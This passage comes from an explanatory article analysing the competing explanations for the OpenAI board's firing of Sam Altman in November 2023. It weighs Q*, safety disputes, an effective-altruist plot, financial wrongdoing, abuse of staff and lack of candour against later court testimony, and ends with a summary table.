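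The later version of the Reuters story also gave Murati a smaller role. In the early version, she told employees about the letter, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Board Didn't Receive A Letter About Q* interpreted Reuters as saying that she had blamed the letter for Altman's dismissal. In the later version, an OpenAI spokesperson says her message only alerted staff to certain media stories, without commenting on their accuracy.

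A person familiar with the matter soon told The Verge that the board never received such a letter and that research progress had nothing to do with the firing. Platformer also reported that no letter about Q* had reached the board. These sources were anonymous too, so readers at the time had little reason to prefer one side. Even without a letter, a researcher could have raised the subject informally with Sutskever, who was both a director and chief scientist.

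The project itself was real. According to The Decoder, Altman called the reports about it an "unfortunate leak", a phrase he is unlikely to have used for a made-up story. Leaked information suggests that OpenAI later renamed the project Strawberry and released it in September 2024 as o1, a model that spends longer reasoning before it answers.

Q* can be dropped as an explanation for the firing. Nothing published since 2023 connects it with the directors' decision. It is absent from Toner's examples on the podcast, from the six incidents that a lawyer put to McCauley, and from the published parts of Sutskever's deposition. The directors had good reason to mention it, because a hidden and dangerous discovery would have been a far better public defence than a dispute over who owned a fund. They might have kept it secret in 2023, but they had no need to in 2025, when anyone could use o1. The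 directors were also talking seriously about firing Altman by late October, and Sutskever had been considering it for at least a year.

The story probably spread so widely because of a coincidence. The day before his dismissal, Altman told a summit in San Francisco that he had recently been in the room as OpenAI pushed "the frontier of discovery forward", and afterwards the remark sounded like a clue to why the board had fired him.

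### Caution against commercial speed

The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith*, written while Altman seemed to be on his way to Microsoft, offered a broader theory that did not depend on any single discovery. It called the firing "less a managerial dispute than a religious schism", in which Altman wanted to push AI research forward quickly and his opponents feared it was going too far. This was an interpretation rather than a report of what the directors thought. The article attributed the idea to "many tech observers" and said only that Altman's rivals "seem to belong" to the cautious camp.

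The technology journalists Kara Swisher and Alex Heath reported a more specific version of the theory, that opposition to Altman's pursuit of profit had come to a head over DevDay, the conference earlier that month where he announced customised versions of ChatGPT. According to Toner, the directors' discussions were already serious before DevDay, though the conference may have annoyed people.

OpenAI was divided over such questions. In a 2019 email to staff, Altman called the camps "tribes". Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury in 2026 that she had watched the company become less focused on research and more on products, according to The Mendocino Voice. After Altman's return, she worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness. Her account of the company's direction is still believable,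 but it isn't evidence of what the four directors were thinking when they voted.

The earliest direct evidence on whether the board fired Altman over safety came from Emmett Shear, whom it had just hired as interim chief executive. At about one in the morning on Monday 20 November, Shear (2023) posted a statement saying that he had checked the board's reasoning before he took the job. He wrote that the directors had not removed Altman "over any specific disagreement on safety" and that their reasoning was "completely different from that". He added that he wasn't crazy enough to take the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models. He did not explain the board's reasoning, but he said the directors had handled the process and communications very badly, and he promised to hire an independent investigator to produce a full report.

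Some readers argued that Shear would have left out the word "specific" if safety had played no part. That is a reasonable reading of a careful statement, but it is hard to reconcile with "completely different". Shear was more definite in a later interview. He said he didn't think Altman and the board disagreed significantly about the dangers of AI or how soon it would advance, and that he had seen no evidence that such a disagreement caused the dispute.

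Shear had a reason to play down safety that Monday because he was trying to calm employees, customers and Microsoft. He also knew only what the directors had told him, and according to press reports he could not get their detailed reasoning in writing. But his statement is a useful record of what they were saying in private within three days of the firing. It agrees with what Toner told *The Wall Street Journal* about two weeks later, so she is unlikely to have invented that explanation in response to the criticism after Altman's return.

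### Whether the alleged lies about safety made it a safety dispute

The later testimony has divided readers because several of Altman's alleged false statements concerned safety reviews. Futurism's *Under Oath* treats Murati's account of what Altman told her about the GPT-4 Turbo review as the most striking part of her testimony. The Verge's report, as republished by TechYes (2026), presents the same episode as an example of her complaints about management.

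People who think the firing was about honesty can point out that the directors objected each time to what Altman had said or left out, not to the models, and that several of their other complaints had nothing to do with safety. Murati's own criticism was of his management, and OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review ruled out product safety as a cause. Even thezvi, who is very worried about advanced AI, wrote that the supposed decision to skip the review of GPT-4 Turbo was "not crazy" and objected instead to the alleged lie about the lawyers' opinion.

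The argument that the firing was about safety starts with the board's job. The part-time directors could not inspect the models themselves, so they depended on Altman to tell them whether the safety reviews had taken place. The Mendocino Voice reported that McCauley described growing doubts about the board's oversight of the for-profit business at a time when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". David Schizer, a governance expert paid by Musk's side, told the jury that AI safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission, so its board should not tolerate a false statement about a review. Toner told *The Wall Street Journal* that the directors' goal was to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission", according to Fortune. On this view, the directors might have tolerated a chief executive who was not fully truthful if the company had made something less important.

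These readings conflict less than their proponents tend to think, because one is about what Altman did and the other is about why it mattered so much. If Altman had openly told the directors that two of the GPT-4 enhancements lacked approval and that Microsoft had run an unapproved test in India, they would probably have complained, but nothing in their testimony suggests that they would have fired him. If he had been truthful about every safety review, they would still have had the startup fund, the alleged misquotation of McCauley and the complaints from his executives to consider. thezvi considers the misquotation alone enough to require dismissal, though no director has said so.

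The reasons the directors listed therefore fit a dispute over Sam Altman's honesty better than a clash over how fast to develop AI. The second explanation holds only in a narrower form, which is that the directors' beliefs about AI made them much less willing to work with a chief executive they didn't trust. Some of them may also have wanted OpenAI to slow down, but they have not given that as a reason for the firing.

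### A plot by effective altruists

Some of Altman's supporters went further and claimed that effective altruists on the board had tried to destroy OpenAI. thezvi says Altman's allies had told this story "since day one". He strongly disagrees with it, so he may exaggerate how organised the allies were. But the idea was circulating by the following week, when Platformer linked to an article in *The Wall Street Journal* about the movement's struggles "in high-profile roles at FTX and OpenAI". Effective altruists were easy to blame in November 2023 because FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's best-known donors, had collapsed a year earlier.

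The theory relied mainly on the directors' associations, and OpenAI's lawyers returned to these two years later. In Sutskever's deposition, Sarah Eddy set out a chain of connections leading from Toner to Anthropic:

- Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation with close ties to effective altruism. Sutskever had "vague knowledge" of this.
- Open Philanthropy was associated with Holden Karnofsky. Sutskever believed that it was, or at least had been.
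- Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei. Sutskever confirmed this.
- Daniela and Dario Amodei are brother and sister, and both work at Anthropic. Sutskever confirmed this too, after correcting Eddy, who had accidentally said the siblings were married.
- Karnofsky was himself associated with Anthropic. Sutskever thought this had been true "at least at some point".

Eddy then asked about Toner's October 2023 paper, which had praised Anthropic, and later about the merger talks. She also asked whether Sutskever had considered Toner and McCauley experts in AI safety, but his lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, objected and he never answered. Agnolucci called the questions about Toner's connections irrelevant and a waste of time. Eddy replied that the magistrate judge had ruled the events of November 2023 relevant to the case.

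Sutskever's answers establish very little about the firing. They connect Toner to Anthropic through a foundation, Karnofsky's link to it, his wife and her brother, and Sutskever was sure only about the family. He did not say when Karnofsky had been associated with Anthropic, and a tie that began after 2023 could not have influenced Toner's vote. In the published pages, Eddy does not mention effective altruism or ask whether Toner had acted on anyone's behalf. The order of her questions still suggested a motive. That was useful to OpenAI because jurors might discount testimony against Altman from a director who seemed close to a competitor.

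The directors' apparent priorities are better evidence of the movement's influence than this chain of acquaintances. Toner told OpenAI's executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission, and people who expect AI to threaten humanity are more likely than most to believe this. During the crisis, Murati told Altman that the directors did not want his "hand on agi". The directors were also willing to discuss a merger with Anthropic. All this fits a board that cared more about the dangers of AI than about OpenAI's survival.

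But most of it dates from after the vote, and caring about AI risk does not make someone part of a plot. Sutskever, who was not an effective altruist, feared AGI at least as much as anyone on the board. If Shear was right that Altman and the directors held similar beliefs about AI's dangers, those beliefs can't explain why they fell out.

The strongest reply to the theory that effective altruists plotted the firing is that the case against Altman depended on two people outside the movement. Sutskever supplied a memo and a vote, and Murati supplied screenshots. Both had their own reasons for complaining about Altman, and a plot by effective altruists would have needed their help. After Sutskever's deposition became public, the commentator Daniel Eth, quoted by thezvi, wrote that the firing looked like "overwhelmingly an Ilya & Mira led effort". He thought effective altruism had played a minor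 role and ended up as the scapegoat.

Eth's reply goes a little too far, because the independent directors had their own complaints and cast three of the four votes. Toner's ties to the movement may well have affected how she weighed what she was told and how much disruption she would accept. No published evidence shows that the movement or anyone at Anthropic planned the firing, so the theory of a plot can be rejected, though some influence on individual directors remains possible.

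thezvi suggests that effective altruism may have mattered in the opposite way. He thinks that warnings like Peter Thiel's made Altman and his allies afraid of "the safety people", and that this fear led Altman to try to force Toner off the board and to lie in the process. If so, fear of a plot helped to cause the firing that Altman's supporters then blamed on a plot. The idea is speculative, because nobody has shown that Thiel's warning influenced Altman's decision, and Toner's paper had given him a simpler reason to be angry with her.

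### Hidden financial or legal wrongdoing

The board's accusation was so vague that many people assumed it hid something worse, and attention turned to Altman's investments. The Nation wrote that the hint of deception might be significant because he had reportedly been travelling in the Middle East, asking sovereign wealth funds to put billions into a new AI chip company. Press reports said that Sutskever and his allies objected to Altman's use of OpenAI's name in such projects. According to Platformer, "squads of investigative reporters" were soon going through his holdings.

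OpenAI's management had already rejected the idea of a crime. In an internal memo that Axios obtained during the crisis, it told staff that the firing was not a response to "malfeasance". The executives who ran the company that weekend wanted Altman back, so they were not neutral, but the independent directors have not contradicted them on this since. The directors don't accuse Altman of theft or fraud in their published accounts, and their main examples do not include the chip venture. In its summary of the WilmerHale review, OpenAI also ruled out concern about its finances as a cause.

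The theory of hidden wrongdoing survives only as a charge that Altman failed to disclose his ownership of the startup fund. In thezvi's summary of Hagey's reporting, Altman said the ownership was temporary and arranged for tax reasons. That explanation doesn't suggest a crime, but it doesn't address Toner's complaint that he never told the board.

### Abusive treatment of staff

While Altman was negotiating his return, an anonymous letter appeared briefly on the code-hosting site GitHub. Its writers claimed to be from OpenAI and accused Altman and Brockman of "a disturbing pattern of deceit and manipulation". Musk shared a link and wrote that the concerns seemed "worth investigating". Platformer reported that the board never received the letter and that it contained few specifics.

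The letter sounds a lot like what Sutskever had written privately about the same two men, but nobody has established who wrote it. It should not count as evidence, because employees with a real grievance could have written it, but so could anyone who had read the board's statement.

In December 2023, *The Washington Post* reported that complaints about Altman's allegedly abusive behaviour had been a major factor in the directors' decision. Toner supported this in her May 2024 podcast interview, saying that two executives had used the phrase "psychological abuse" when describing Altman to the board, and that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support his return.

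Both executives, very likely Sutskever and Murati, have since testified. Murati described Altman spreading distrust among top executives, according to the summary in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). But neither mentions abuse in the published reports of their testimony. They may have used stronger words in private than they were willing to repeat in court, or Toner may have remembered the most dramatic thing they said.

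Nearly all this evidence concerns a few senior people. Joshua Achiam, who was less senior and openly disagreed with Altman, remembered being treated generously. Fear of retaliation might explain some of the signatures on the employees' letter, but many signers had other reasons. The evidence supports a narrower version of the explanation, that Altman undermined and misled some of his top executives. The evidence that he mistreated staff more widely is weak.

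### The board's own reason

Many people treated the directors' own explanation, that Altman's lack of candour had hindered the board's work, as a euphemism for something worse.

Later evidence suggests that the board's stated reason for firing Altman concealed little. After Sutskever's deposition came out, one of thezvi's readers concluded that it had been the real reason all along. Toner's and McCauley's testimony, the memo and OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review all support this. McCauley told the court that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice. It is the only explanation from November 2023 that the directors who made the decision have since repeated under oath.

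The statement left things out, including Altman's resistance to oversight, his treatment of executives and Sutskever's probable personal grievance. Nothing in it suggested that two of Altman's closest colleagues were behind much of the case against him.

That the directors gave their real reason does not prove that they were right about Altman, who denies trying to deceive them.

The table sets out how each explanation has fared.

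| Explanation | First source | Best later evidence | Present standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous discovery, Q* | Reuters, from two unnamed people | The directors' published accounts do not mention it | Dropped as a cause, though the project was real |
| Caution against commercial speed | Press commentary, including The Nation | McCauley's testimony on safety reviews; Shear's denial | Narrower: safety made dishonesty matter more |
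| A plot by effective altruists | Altman's allies, according to thezvi | Sutskever's testimony that he wrote the memo, mostly with Murati's screenshots | Dropped as a plot; some influence on individual directors is possible |
| Financial or legal wrongdoing | Speculation about Altman's investments | Toner's testimony about the startup fund | Narrower: failure to disclose an interest |
| Abusive treatment of staff | *The Washington Post*, December 2023 | Murati's testimony and her 2022 list of complaints | Narrower: mistreatment of some senior executives |
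| Lack of candour | The board's statement of 17 November 2023 | Toner's and McCauley's testimony; the memo | Stands as the directors' main reason, but incomplete; deliberate lying unproven |
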